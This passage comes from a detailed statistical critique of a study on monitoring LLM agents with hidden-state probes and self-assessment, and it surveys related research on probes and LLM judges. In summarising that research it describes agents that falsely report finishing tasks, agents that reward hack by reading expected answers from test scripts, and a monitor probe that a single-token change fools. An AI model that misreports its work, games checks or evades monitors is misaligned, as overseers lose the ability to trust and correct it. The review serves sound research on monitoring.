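With six tasks, that gives a *p*-value of about 0.12 and a 95 percent interval for the lead of −0.16 to 1.01, so the data are compatible with either a large advantage for the probe or none. More than half of the total lead comes from the Liar Paradox task. Without it, the probe's mean effect drops to +0.16 and its lead to +0.24.

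The comparisons of each monitor with no monitor are equally inconclusive. The 95 percent interval for the probe's mean effect on quality is −0.56 to 1.50. Its effect on repetition looks stronger, but it varies so much between tasks that the interval is −1.80 to 0.51.

Khan and Khan also count wins, and they credit the unmonitored agent with three of the six tasks. That count makes both monitors look worse than they were. All three conditions tied on startup design, and the agent with the probe tied the unmonitored agent on the database task. The unmonitored agent beat both monitored versions only on the Ship of Theseus task.

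### Runs in which nothing happened

A monitor can change a run only if it raises an alarm while steps remain. In a six-step run with checks after steps 2, 4 and 6, guidance from the third check comes too late.

Khan and Khan don't say how many alarms went off in the second batch, but their training data allow a rough estimate. When they collected steps for this batch's probe, self-assessment labeled 3 of 32 as degraded. If it flagged the same share of steps in the test runs, and each check were independent, the chance that neither of the first two checks raised an alarm would be (29/32)², or 82 percent. The agent would then have received no help in about 15 of the 18 runs with self-assessment. At the higher rate from an earlier collection, 10 of 35 steps, it would have received no help in about nine.

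This would help explain what Khan and Khan call the "presence effect". In several experiments, the agent's work scored at least as well as an unmonitored agent's even though the monitor never intervened. They suggest three possible reasons: bias in the model's scoring of its own work, random variation, and "latent priming from companion initialization". The last seems unlikely, because a language model carries nothing over from one call to the next except the text in its prompt, and without an intervention the agent's prompt contains nothing from the monitor. Biased scoring would favor these runs only if the scoring model could distinguish them from unmonitored ones. Random variation requires no such assumption, and sampling at temperature 1.0 produces a lot of it.

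Runs without an intervention could serve as a placebo group. The gap between their average score and the baseline average shows how far averages move by chance, and a monitor's effect should be clearly larger than that gap. Khan and Khan treat the presence effect as a hypothesis for later work and give no figures for it.

### One model in every role

Gemma 4 E4B wrote the agent's steps, assessed them, wrote the guidance, supplied the probe's training labels and scored the results. This could make the guidance look more useful than it is. The guidance reflects what Gemma rates as progress, so an agent that follows it will produce text that Gemma rates highly, but a person reading the same steps might see no improvement.

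This problem affects the comparison between the two monitors less, because the same judge scored both. But the comparison does depend on both monitors giving similar guidance. A probe writes no advice, and Khan and Khan don't say what text the program adds to the agent's prompt after a probe alarm. If the text is a fixed message, the two monitors differed in their advice as well as their detection method, and the wording could explain the probe's lead. If the model writes the text, that takes an extra call, which the probe's reported overhead of zero doesn't include.

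The probe was also trained on a subset of the six-task bank that Khan and Khan used to test it. If it mainly recognizes certain tasks, its results might not hold for new ones.

### The advice to switch monitors off for structured tasks

Khan and Khan consider the link between task type and a monitor's benefit their most useful finding. They recommend considering a monitor for tasks prone to loops or drift and omitting it for structured tasks, where the "companion causes harm". They base this recommendation on a table of average effects by task type, but three of the table's six numbers do not match the per-task results.

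| Task type | Self-assessment, printed | Self-assessment, recomputed | Probe, printed | Probe, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-prone | +0.37 | −0.06 | +0.61 | +0.61 |
| Drift-prone | +0.22 | +0.22 | +0.44 | +0.44 |
| Structured | −0.29 | −0.03 | 0.00 | +0.37 |

Each recomputed value is the simple average of the results from two tasks. For self-assessment on structured tasks, for example, the average of −0.82 and +0.77 is −0.025.

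The errors are in the task-type table, since its averages are inconsistent with the overall means that Khan and Khan report. Each type has two tasks, so the average of the three type averages must equal the mean over all six tasks. The type averages recomputed from the per-task results give +0.045 and +0.47, in line with the reported means, while the printed averages give +0.10 and +0.35.

The corrected numbers don't support the advice. Self-assessment has an average effect close to zero on both loop-prone and structured tasks. The probe has a positive average effect on all three types, and its effects on the two structured tasks were 0.00 and +0.73. A developer who followed the advice would have switched the probe off for the algorithm task, where it had one of its better results. The Ship of Theseus was the only task on which both monitors did worse than no monitor, and it belongs to a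 type for which Khan and Khan suggest using one.

The corrected table doesn't support leaving monitors on for structured tasks either. Two tasks of the same type often differ far more than the type averages do. The probe's average effects by task type range from +0.37 to +0.61, while its effects on the two loop-prone tasks differ by 2.86. Task type may well matter, since an agent with a clear deliverable has a natural stopping point, but testing this would require many tasks of each type.

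### Small models

In the third batch, Khan and Khan tried self-assessment with two much smaller models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The monitor intervened an average of 1.2 times with Qwen and 0.8 times with Llama. Average quality changed by 0.000 for both models, and none of the six combinations of model and task improved. Khan and Khan take this as a sign that models with fewer than about 3 billion parameters may be unable to act on guidance.

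The zeros could also come from how quality was measured. In this batch, a simple formula based mainly on the length and completeness of a response replaced the model's scores. If no combination improved and the average change was zero, the score must have been the same with and without the monitor in all six cases. Text sampled from a language model varies from run to run, so a score that never changes is probably at its maximum or too coarse to show a difference. The repetition measure fell by 0.121 for Llama, compared with a rise of 0.006 for Qwen. The drop for Llama could be chance or an effect of the guidance.

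Even a real lack of benefit could have several causes. The small model also did the monitoring, so it may have misjudged the agent's status or written poor advice, and the agent may have been able to follow better advice. Giving the small agents guidance written by Gemma would separate these explanations. The batch did not include a probe, so it did not test whether probes work at this scale.

### How uncertain the AUROC of 0.840 is

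The study's only figure for detection accuracy is the probe's AUROC of 0.840. It comes from the earlier collection, in which self-assessment labeled 10 steps degraded and 25 on track. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the standard error of such a figure. If *A* is the AUROC, *m* the number of degraded steps and *n* the number of on-track steps, then

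standard error = √{[*A*(1 − *A*) + (*m* − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n* − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / *mn*}

*Q*₁ is the chance that two random degraded steps both score higher than a random on-track step, and *Q*₂ is the chance that one random degraded step scores higher than two random on-track steps. The usual approximations are *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*), which come to 0.724 and 0.767 here. The rest is arithmetic:

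√[(0.134 + 0.167 + 1.473) / 250] ≈ 0.084

The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, from 0.67 to the maximum of 1.00. A probe that scored 0.67 would rank about a third of all pairs wrongly.

Even this interval is too narrow, first because the formula treats Khan and Khan's 35 steps as independent. At eight steps per task, they probably come from only about five runs. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* warns of the same problem when one patient contributes several lesions. If the 35 steps carried only as much information as half as many independent steps, the interval would start at about 0.60.

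The formula also assumes one fixed probe, but in cross-validation each fold's probe is slightly different, which adds variation. In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) simulated classifiers with a true accuracy of 75 percent and compared their cross-validated accuracy with their accuracy on 10,000 new examples. With 100 examples, about three times as many as Khan and Khan had, the cross-validated figure could easily be off by about 10 percentage points in either direction, whereas simple coin-toss statistics would give about 7.

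Choosing the best of four layers probably inflated the score as well, as calculated earlier. Such inflation tends to be larger in small samples. Varoquaux applied almost 50 common variants of a classifier to brain scans whose labels he had altered so that the true accuracy was 50 percent. The variants scored between 44 and 52 percent with data from twelve scanning sessions, but one reached 71 percent with data from only four.

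Layer 28 may have beaten the runner-up, layer 20, by only three correctly ranked pairs of steps. The scores of all four layers are multiples of 0.02, as they would be with five folds of two degraded and five on-track steps each. Each fold would then have ten pairs of one degraded and one on-track step, and each correctly ranked pair, out of 50 in total, would add 0.02 to the average score. On this reading, the probe at layer 28 ranked 42 pairs correctly and the probe at layer 20 ranked 39.

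The AUROC of 0.840 also seems to come from a different probe than the one that helped the agent. For the second batch, Khan and Khan collected new training data, the 32 steps of which only three were labeled degraded. Cross-validation gave no valid score because some folds contained no degraded steps, and AUROC needs at least one degraded and one normal step. The abstract therefore reports the quality gain of +0.471 alongside an AUROC from an earlier data set, and the detection accuracy of the probe behind that gain is unknown.

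They plan to collect at least 200 examples of each kind in future work, which would solve the sample size problem. At the same AUROC, the formula would give an interval from 0.80 to 0.88. The examples would have to come from many separate runs.

### Why better outcomes don't show better detection

Even if a larger study confirmed that agents with a probe do better work than agents with self-assessment, it would not show that the probe detects degraded reasoning better, because the quality of the work also depends on what the program does after an alarm and how the agent reacts.

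*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) shows that a monitor can predict failure accurately and still make an agent perform worse when its predictions trigger interventions. The researchers trained a small language model to predict from an agent's steps whether the run would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94 on tasks it had not seen. During live runs, whenever it predicted failure, the program undid the agent's latest action and let the agent try again. On HotpotQA questions, this left GLM-4.7's success rate unchanged at 70 percent but reduced MiniMax-M2.1's from 64 to 38 percent. The detector was somewhat less accurate on MiniMax's runs, but its AUROC was still high, at 0.90 compared with 0.97 for GLM's. Most of the harm came from alarms in the first two steps, when the agent often already had the right answer and then abandoned it.

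Another condition replaced the detector with random alarms at the same frequency. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, the success rate was 57 percent without a monitor, 51 percent with the detector and 49 percent with random alarms. A good detector thus had almost the same effect on the agent's success as random alarms, and the two-point difference between them is well within chance on 100 questions.

The wording of the message mattered too. In another version, the program left the action in place and added a message to the agent's context. When a message written by the agent's own model replaced a generic warning, with the same detector, Qwen's success rate rose from 50 to 54 percent, while MiniMax's fell from 37 to 25 percent. It is therefore a serious gap that Khan and Khan don't describe the message that follows a probe alarm.

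A poor detector could just as easily look good. An agent circling a paradox might benefit from an occasional reminder to sum up and move on, whenever it arrives. If so, a probe that sent such reminders at random would reduce repetition and raise quality scores despite having an AUROC of 0.5. Khan and Khan could have tested this by adding a fourth condition in which alarms occurred at random, as often as the probe's, and triggered the same message.

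Outcomes are still worth measuring, since a developer installs a monitor to get better work from the agent. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a study of failure prediction for coding agents, recommends both reporting AUROC within the same task and judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, because good results on one measure don't imply good results on the other.

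The experiment could have measured detection without many more runs. The 18 runs without a monitor contain 108 steps. Two people could label each step as degraded or on track without seeing either monitor's output, and both monitors could then classify the same steps. If about 10 percent of the steps were degraded, the result would be imprecise, but it would compare the two monitors directly on labels that neither had produced.

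### What the authors disclose

Khan and Khan acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They call their work a feasibility study and list the small data set, the labels taken from self-assessment, the self-scored quality, the overlapping tasks and the missing significance tests. They report that the second data set gave no valid AUROC, and their future work includes fixing a programming error that had stopped their three-way statistical comparison. They also say that claims about held-out tasks, other models and real deployments remain unproven.

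The paper doesn't mention the errors in its task-type table, which affect the conclusion it presents as most practical. Other parts of the paper also look unfinished. Five of the 15 references have placeholder identification numbers, and the looping study by Pipis and colleagues seems to be listed under a different title and with different co-authors.

No replication or corrected version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Khan and Khan say they will publish their code and data. The quality scores of the 54 runs would be enough to check whether each of the three effects of −0.82 comes from a single run. A log of the alarms would show how many runs either monitor had a chance to change.

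## Other tests of probes and LLM judges on the same data

Khan and Khan did not score their two monitors against the same independent labels. Other researchers have done so with probes and language-model judges, but their labels mark faults other than degraded reasoning, and the judge is often a different model from the one that did the work.

### False reports of success

The closest test comes from Xu and colleagues, whose MCAIR probe detects agents that falsely report completing a task. In one run, the agent had to download and summarize the proceedings of a 2033 physics conference. The download failed, but the agent wrote a summary anyway and reported that it had finished and saved the work. False reporting differs from degraded reasoning, since an agent can loop for a long time and then admit failure.

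Five of the nine types of task in the 3,210 runs were impossible, for example because the file reader was broken or the file to download did not exist. People labeled the agent's report on an impossible task false if it would lead a user to believe the agent had done what was asked. They found 940 false reports and 839 honest ones. The other 1,431 runs were successes on solvable tasks. Written rules covered borderline cases. For example, if the agent had to count something in a missing file, an answer of −1 was honest because it signals a problem, while 0 was false.

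The judges were GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each was given the task, the files and the final report, either on their own, with the last 30 percent of the run, or with the whole run. The table compares the probe with the best of the six combinations of judge and input, which always used DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Agent's model | F1, probe | F1, best judge | AUROC, probe | AUROC, best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
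| Qwen3-14B | 0.791 | 0.766 | 0.923 | 0.844 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.801 | 0.734 | 0.909 | 0.825 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.786 | 0.702 | 0.934 | 0.838 |

On average, the probe scored 0.059 higher in F1 and 0.086 higher in AUROC. It detected 83 to 88 percent of the false reports, and 22 to 27 percent of its alarms were wrong. Showing a judge more of the run did not always help. On Qwen3-8B's runs, GPT-4o-mini had an AUROC of 0.79 when given only the final report and 0.72 when given the whole run, perhaps because the extra text was mostly irrelevant.

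### Recognizing impossible tasks

All 940 false reports come from impossible tasks, so a detector can get a high AUROC without reading the reports at all. Suppose it identifies impossible tasks perfectly but can't tell a false report from an honest one. It then scores every false report above every success and ties it with every honest failure. Qwen3-14B's runs include 478 successes and 259 honest failures, so the AUROC would be

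(478 + 259/2) / (478 + 259) = 0.82

The best judge was only slightly better, at 0.844. For Qwen3-8B and Gemma, the same calculation gives 0.82 and 0.80.

The probe must also be separating false reports from honest ones to some extent. Even if it ranked every false report above every success, it would need an AUROC of about 0.78 between false and honest reports to reach 0.923 overall. The minimum is about 0.75 for Qwen3-8B and 0.83 for Gemma, assuming the test sets had the same mix of runs as the full data.

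Part of the probe's lead could still come from the wording of the tasks. Xu and colleagues took the impossible tasks from an earlier benchmark and had GPT-5.5 write the solvable ones, so the two groups may differ in style. Unlike a judge that has seen no examples, a trained probe can learn these differences. Pooled AUROCs for failure prediction have a similar weakness.

The probe also depended on having seen similar tasks. When Xu and colleagues left all PDF tasks out of its training, its AUROC on Qwen3-8B's PDF runs was still 0.90, but when they left out the web tasks, its AUROC on those was 0.498, no better than guessing. Adding four labeled examples for each combination of agent prompt and label type, at most 36 examples, raised the web AUROC to 0.84. The judges had no training examples for any task, so they might have beaten the probe on unfamiliar web tasks, but the paper doesn't report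 their scores on these separately.

### What the MCAIR alarms changed

Xu and colleagues also used the probe to correct agents. Whenever the probe's score passed 0.5, during the run or before the final report, the program prompted the agent to check what evidence it had actually obtained. The table shows the share of false reports with and without this correction, under two versions of the agent's instructions.

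| Agent's model | Instruction | No monitor | With probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Don't give up | 80.9% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Report limits honestly | 33.1% | 9.8% |
| Gemma3-12B | Don't give up | 57.9% | 18.4% |
| Gemma3-12B | Report limits honestly | 37.7% | 14.0% |

False reports fell by an average of 40.6 percentage points, which the abstract gives as 40.6 percent. Relative to the rates without a monitor, they fell by about 70 percent.

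All the tasks in this experiment were impossible, so an agent that always admitted failure would have scored perfectly. The experiment therefore can't show how often a false alarm would make an agent deny having done work it had completed. It also didn't have the program request the same check at random or in every run for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depended on the probe's accuracy.

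### Agents that cheat the checker

Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, tested a probe on a different kind of misconduct, reward hacking. An agent reward hacks when it passes a check without doing the intended work, for example by reading the expected answers out of the test script. A small separate model with 14 million parameters reads the text of the run and turns it into 128 numbers, which a logistic regression classifies. Because the probe doesn't use the agent's hidden states, it works for agents built on closed models, but it gives no evidence about what those hidden states contain.

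On the 442 runs that both the probe and GPT-5.4 as judge scored, the probe had an AUROC of 0.965 and the judge 0.951. At a threshold that allows 5 percent false alarms, the probe caught 91 percent of the hacks and the judge caught 71 percent. The abstract presents the result as a near-tie, but it compares the judge's AUROC on those 442 runs with the probe's on 690 runs, which was 0.947.

In the 248 runs missing from the judge's set, agents were told to hack but did not earn a reward by hacking. The labels count these runs as clean, and the probe learned to do the same in training. GPT-5.4 gave them a median suspicion score of 0.94, compared with 0.05 for ordinary runs. Belenky and colleagues left them out of the comparison because the agents' reasoning discusses the instruction to hack, which a judge can reasonably find suspicious.

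The probe relied heavily on the agent's written reasoning. Without that text, its AUROC fell from 0.947 to 0.621, and a version trained from scratch on runs without reasoning reached only 0.763. The score of the benchmark's own judges, tested on a larger set of runs, fell only from 0.947 to 0.917 without the reasoning.

One possible reason is a flaw in the data. The benchmark's developers had a language model rewrite the agents' messages in the hacking runs to remove mentions of hacking, but they don't report rewriting the clean runs. The probe could therefore have learned to detect the rewriting, while nothing would have led the judge to treat it as a sign of hacking. Testing this would require rewriting the clean runs in the same way, which the paper doesn't do.

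The probe was also easy to fool. In one artificial text, changing a single token raised its score from 0.003 to 0.877.

### A judge's verdict and its own hidden states

In the tests described so far, the judges and probes used different models. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, instead trained probes on the judges' own hidden states. The judges were 50 open models that chose the better of two answers, and the labels were human preferences.

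On LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer looks better, the judges chose correctly 45.6 percent of the time and the probes 84.6 percent. But always choosing the shorter answer would have been right 80 percent of the time, and a probe can learn this rule from labels. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6 percent, compared with 50.7 percent for probes trained on shuffled labels. The judges' hidden states therefore contained information about quality that their verdicts did not reflect.

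The probes' advantage was much smaller on benchmarks where length revealed little about which answer was better. On three of the eight benchmarks, the probes were between 2.7 points worse and 1.5 points better than the judges' verdicts, averaged over both orders of the answers. The probes had no advantage when the judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric. That task is closer to a status check, which assesses a single run with no other run for comparison.

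*JudgeBreak*, a 2026 benchmark of text quality, again uses judges that differ from the probed model. Across 95 settings, from fiction to academic reviews, probes on Qwen3-32B chose the better of two texts 78.1 percent of the time. The best reward model (a model trained to score text) or prompted GPT-5.4 judge did so 70.1 percent of the time. The probes came first in only 43 settings, so their higher average depends on large leads in some settings.

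The probes had their largest lead on creative writing rated by experts, where they reached 96 percent and the reward models 11 to 15 percent. Scores that low mean the reward models detected the difference the experts cared about but usually chose the text the experts rated lower. Reversing their choices would have given 85 to 89 percent, and a few labeled examples would have been enough to show that the choices needed reversing. Where annotators disagreed about quality, no method exceeded about 57 percent.

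### Stated confidence and probes on the same questions

Besides asking a model to report its status as a label, a program can ask how confident it is. The table below gives AUROCs for separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with probes on questions about future events. *Not One Belief* (2026) made the comparison twice in each conversation, once after the model's first answer and again after the user had tried to persuade it.

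| Test | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts, Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| Forecasts, GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| Forecasts, GLM-4.5-Air | 0.691 | 0.783 |
| Conversation, first answer | 0.564 | 0.848 |
| Conversation, after persuasion | 0.729 | 0.649 |

The probe and stated confidence tied for only one forecaster, the model whose developers had trained it specifically for forecasting. The probe was still better calibrated there, with an average gap of 0.044 between confidence and accuracy, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. The GLM models had no such training, while their probes learned from 11,835 labeled attempts. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe's lead shrank to 0.055 and was no longer statistically significant after Sarfati and colleagues removed attempts whose reasoning gave the probe the answer.

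These scores may partly reflect how hard the questions were. On the specialized forecaster, probes that read the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, already had an AUROC of about 0.76.

The reversal in the conversation test fits Mehta and Datta's finding that settled hidden states don't imply a right answer. According to *Not One Belief*, the probe's score after persuasion depended more on whether the model kept its answer than on whether the answer was true.

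Model size also affects how well stated confidence works. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that small models gave the highest possible confidence for 87 to 97 percent of inputs, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.68. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.956 for a DeepSeek model and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet on 99 trivia questions. A probe that outperforms stated confidence on a small model may not do so on a strong one.

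Much of what a probe adds may also be available in the model's output probabilities. After the first answer in the conversation test, the probability of the answer and the model's probability that the answer was true both had AUROCs near 0.85, about the same as the probe's. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) compared such measures with a probe on programming problems that models solved in some attempts but not others. On one model, the probe scored 0.842 and the best output measure scored 0.838, but this comparison covers only 19 problems. On another model, the probe scored lower, at 0.677 compared with 0.703. A monitor could likewise read the probability of the label ON_TRACK in a status report instead of just the label.

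Stated confidence can also score well because the task is easy to judge. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.951 for stated confidence on WebShop, the simulated shop that Ruan and colleagues used for their failure probes. The final state of a shopping run usually shows whether the agent bought the right product, so a model that reads the finished run can see the result instead of predicting it. Kaddour and colleagues' coding agents left no such evidence, and the models' estimates were often close to chance.

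### What written reasoning leaves out

In *Reasoning Theater*, Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, tested whether a model has settled on an answer before its reasoning shows it. Goodfire used multiple-choice questions and two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. It predicted each model's final answer partway through the reasoning in three ways: using a probe on the hidden states, having a second language model read the text so far, and interrupting the model to force an answer.

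On MMLU, a set of mostly easier questions that test recall, the probe and the forced answers often revealed the final choice from the beginning, while the model reading the text took longer to identify it. In one case, the probe gave the right answer high confidence before the end of the prompt, yet the model answering the question wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through every option several times. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the gap was much smaller, and all three methods improved as the reasoning went on.

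The forced answers matter for self-assessment because they also revealed, without a probe, what the written reasoning left out. They came from interrupting the model mid-task. Khan and Khan's status prompt instead shows the model a few recent steps in a separate call, which puts it in nearly the same position as an outside reader. Adding the status question to the end of the agent's full record would be closer to forced answering, but nobody seems to have tested whether this makes status reports more accurate.

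The result also depended on the type of probe. On MMLU, a probe that learned which tokens to attend to was 88 percent accurate at predicting the answer, averaged over all points in the reasoning. Linear probes on a single token never exceeded 32 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent.

Testing whether a model has settled on its answer comes closer to detecting degraded reasoning than most of the other tests, because further reasoning after that point often adds nothing. When Goodfire stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as a probe was 95 percent confident of the model's final answer, the model used 68 percent fewer tokens on MMLU and kept 97 percent of its accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, it used 33 percent fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. Sarfati and colleagues saved 30 to 47 percent of tokens on forecasting questions without a probe, by checking how much the model's answers varied when it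 was forced to answer before reasoning. Neither method tests whether the answer is right, since the probe was labeled with the model's own final answers and the other method measures only how much answers vary.

### When the judge also learns from labels

Where these studies found a large lead, the researchers had usually trained the probe on labeled examples of the task but given the judge only a prompt.

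Xu and colleagues' check of their own labels suggests that a judge does much better when given the labeling rules. They gave GPT-4o-mini the full rules, told it that the tasks were impossible, and had it label Qwen3-14B's 584 reports on such tasks. Its labels matched the human labels 96.6 percent of the time. If it had also been told which tasks in the main test were impossible, these labels would have given it an F1 of 0.97, well above the probe's 0.79. A live monitor doesn't have this information in advance, but it can often detect that a download failed or a file reader returned an error.

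Mukherjee and Sitaram gave judges and probes the same labels. The table shows accuracy for the original judge, a fine-tuned version, and a probe with only 41 weights. LoRA uses fewer computing resources than the other kind of fine-tuning.

| Comparison | Original judge | Fine-tuned judge | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, average | 55.0% | 72.4% | 63.4% |
| LoRA, LLMBar only | 43.7% | 88.1% | 77.4% |
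| All weights of a 24-billion-parameter judge | 70.0% | 65.9% | 75.3% |

After fine-tuning with LoRA, the judge scored 9 points higher than the probe on average. Retraining all the weights made the judge worse overall, mainly because its accuracy on safety questions fell sharply. Mukherjee and Sitaram did not tune the settings for that run, and they don't claim that a probe would beat a well-trained judge.

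Better prompts helped the judges less. In another of their tests, judges told to ignore length and position were 61.7 percent accurate, compared with 68.2 percent for the probe. In *JudgeBreak*, optimizing GPT-5.4's prompt with DSPy, an automatic prompt-tuning tool, narrowed the gap on some tasks, but the judge still trailed on the hardest creative and specialized texts.

Training on labels only partly explains the advantage of probes. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that even probes trained without labels, on contrasting pairs of prompts, judged text more accurately than the same models did when prompted. Hidden states can therefore support a more accurate judgment than the one a model writes.

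The probes in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) read the hidden states of small models and learned to reproduce a stronger judge's scores. They did much better than prompting the small models and in many cases came close to the stronger judge. Khan and Khan's probe also learned from a language model's judgments, but it had no stronger judge to learn from.

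## Setting the alarm, acting on it and combining the two monitors

AUROC measures how well a monitor's scores rank cases, but a program has to make a yes-or-no decision. Someone has to choose the score at which the alarm goes off and what happens next. Both choices depend on how often the agent is in trouble and how much harm a false alarm does.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 5 percent of an agent's steps are degraded. A monitor checks every step, detects 80 percent of the degraded ones and wrongly flags 10 percent of the healthy ones. In 1,000 steps, it flags 40 of the 50 degraded steps and 95 of the 950 healthy ones. Only 40 of its 135 alarms, about 30 percent, are correct.

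Catching more degraded steps would barely raise the share of alarms that are correct. Even if the monitor caught all 50, the share would be 34 percent. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 10 to 1 percent instead would raise it to 81 percent, because healthy steps outnumber degraded ones by 19 to 1.

With 95 false alarms for every 40 correct ones, acting on the alarms helps overall only if a correct alarm does at least 2.4 times as much good as a false one does harm.

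### Choosing the threshold

If a score is a well-calibrated probability *p* that the step is degraded, the program should raise an alarm when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

where *F* is the harm of a false alarm and *M* is the harm of a miss. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is twice as bad, it falls to 0.33.

Khan and Khan rank a missed degradation as the worst outcome, followed by a false alarm and then extra computation. They give no numbers for these harms and don't explain how they chose the threshold of 0.55. Their class weights made each degraded step count more than a healthy one in training, so a score of 0.55 meant about a 33 percent chance of degradation for the probe trained on 10 degraded steps out of 35. The probe they used to help the agent had only 3 degraded steps out of 32, each weighted almost ten times as heavily as a healthy one, so the same score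 would mean a chance of only about 11 percent. Using 0.55 for both probes therefore amounts to counting a miss as about twice as bad as a false alarm in the first data set and about eight times as bad in the second. These figures assume that the probes were otherwise well calibrated, which is doubtful with so few examples.

When Kramár and colleagues set thresholds for their Gemini probes, they weighted a percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a percentage point of missed attacks. Under these weights, a single missed attack can still count as worse than a single false alarm, because ordinary requests are far more common than attacks. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, a missed attack would count as about 100 times as bad.

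Uncalibrated scores can also make a threshold misleading. Vasudev and colleagues raised an alarm when their critic, the small model that predicts failure, put the probability of failure above 0.6. Before applying this threshold, they corrected the critic's overconfidence by dividing its log-odds by a constant for each agent. For GLM-4.7 the constant was 8.81, so the critic's original score had to reach 0.97 to trigger an alarm. This reduced interventions from 2.50 to 0.73 per task. For MiniMax-M2.1 the constant was close to 1, and the number of interventions hardly changed.

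### False alarms add up over a run

A 50-step run with a check every two steps has 25 checks. If each check wrongly flags a healthy agent 10 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, 7 percent of healthy runs finish without an alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per check, 22 percent of healthy runs set off at least one alarm. To keep the share of healthy runs with a false alarm to 5 percent, the rate per check would have to be about 0.2 percent.

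In practice, a monitor's errors are correlated, since one that misjudges an unusual run at step 10 may well misjudge it again at step 12. Ruan and colleagues give the example of two checks that each pass 98 percent of the runs that would succeed. Together they pass 98 percent if they stop the same runs, but 96 percent if they stop different ones. With six such checks, anything from 88 to 98 percent could get through, so developers have to measure over whole runs how many successes are lost.

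### A stopping rule with six thresholds

Ruan and colleagues used this measurement in a rule for stopping runs early. A probe scores the agent after each of its first six rounds, and the program ends the run if the score exceeds that round's threshold. The developer chooses what share of otherwise successful runs must pass all six checks, for example 90 percent.

The thresholds come from finished runs with known outcomes. For each round, the program looks at the successful runs that were still going and finds the lowest threshold that lets a required share of them through. To allow for chance, it requires a lower confidence bound on that share to meet the requirement. For example, if the required share is 95 percent and there are 59 successful runs, all 59 have to pass, which puts the bound just over 95 percent. With fewer than 59, the bound cannot reach 95 percent, so the check at that round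 never stops a run.

The required share can differ between rounds. Stopping a run in round 1 saves the most tokens, but the probe may not be reliable until round 3. The program therefore uses a separate set of tasks to try all 46,656 ways of assigning one of six possible shares to each of six rounds. For a 90 percent target, it rejects any combination that keeps fewer than 92 percent of the successful runs, to leave a safety margin. It then picks the remaining combination that saves the most tokens. If none qualifies, it stops no runs.

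The table shows the share of generated tokens that the rule saved on held-out test tasks. The middle column is for a rule with a single threshold at the best round.

| Environment and model | Six thresholds, 90% survive | One threshold, 90% survive | Six thresholds, 95% survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2% | 40.1% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3% | 29.9% | 26.8% |
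| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7% | 22.0% | 17.2% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9% | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.9% | 19.2% | 20.6% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 2.8% | 13.6% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.7% | 11.4% | 10.7% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-1.7B | 4.3% | 3.7% | 2.4% |

The savings are smallest in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks that the team included as a stress test. Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in only 106 of 477 runs there, which left few successes for setting thresholds. As a result, the rule rarely stopped a run, which is a safer error than stopping runs that would have succeeded.

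On average, the share of successful runs that survived was close to the target, but individual repetitions varied more. When Ruan and colleagues repeated the procedure 20 times with different splits of the TextCraft data for Qwen-2.5-7B, the survival rate fell below some targets in up to 4 repetitions with the safety margin and up to 12 without it.

A survival rate of 90 percent still means losing one success in ten. If the saved tokens were used for new tasks of the same kind, the best case in the table would yield about 2.3 times as many successes per token (0.90/0.398), and WebShop with Llama about 1.2 times as many. Ruan and colleagues did not test this use of the savings.

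### What a guarantee costs

A developer who wants a guarantee can freeze the finished rule and test it on new runs. If all *n* successful runs in this test survive, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the true survival rate is at least

0.05^(1/*n*)

However good the probe is, *n* has to be at least 149 for a guarantee of 98 percent and at least 299 for 99 percent. An agent that succeeds as rarely as Qwen3-1.7B did in ALFWorld would need about 670 runs to produce 149 successes and about 1,350 to produce 299.

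With the minimum sample of 149 successes, a rule fails the test if it loses even one. A rule that truly preserves 99 percent of successes has only a 22 percent chance of preserving all 149, so it would usually not qualify for the 98 percent guarantee. Allowing one lost success raises the minimum sample to 236 successes. The guarantee covers only runs like those in the test, so new kinds of tasks require new data.

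### Stopping runs on a fixed budget

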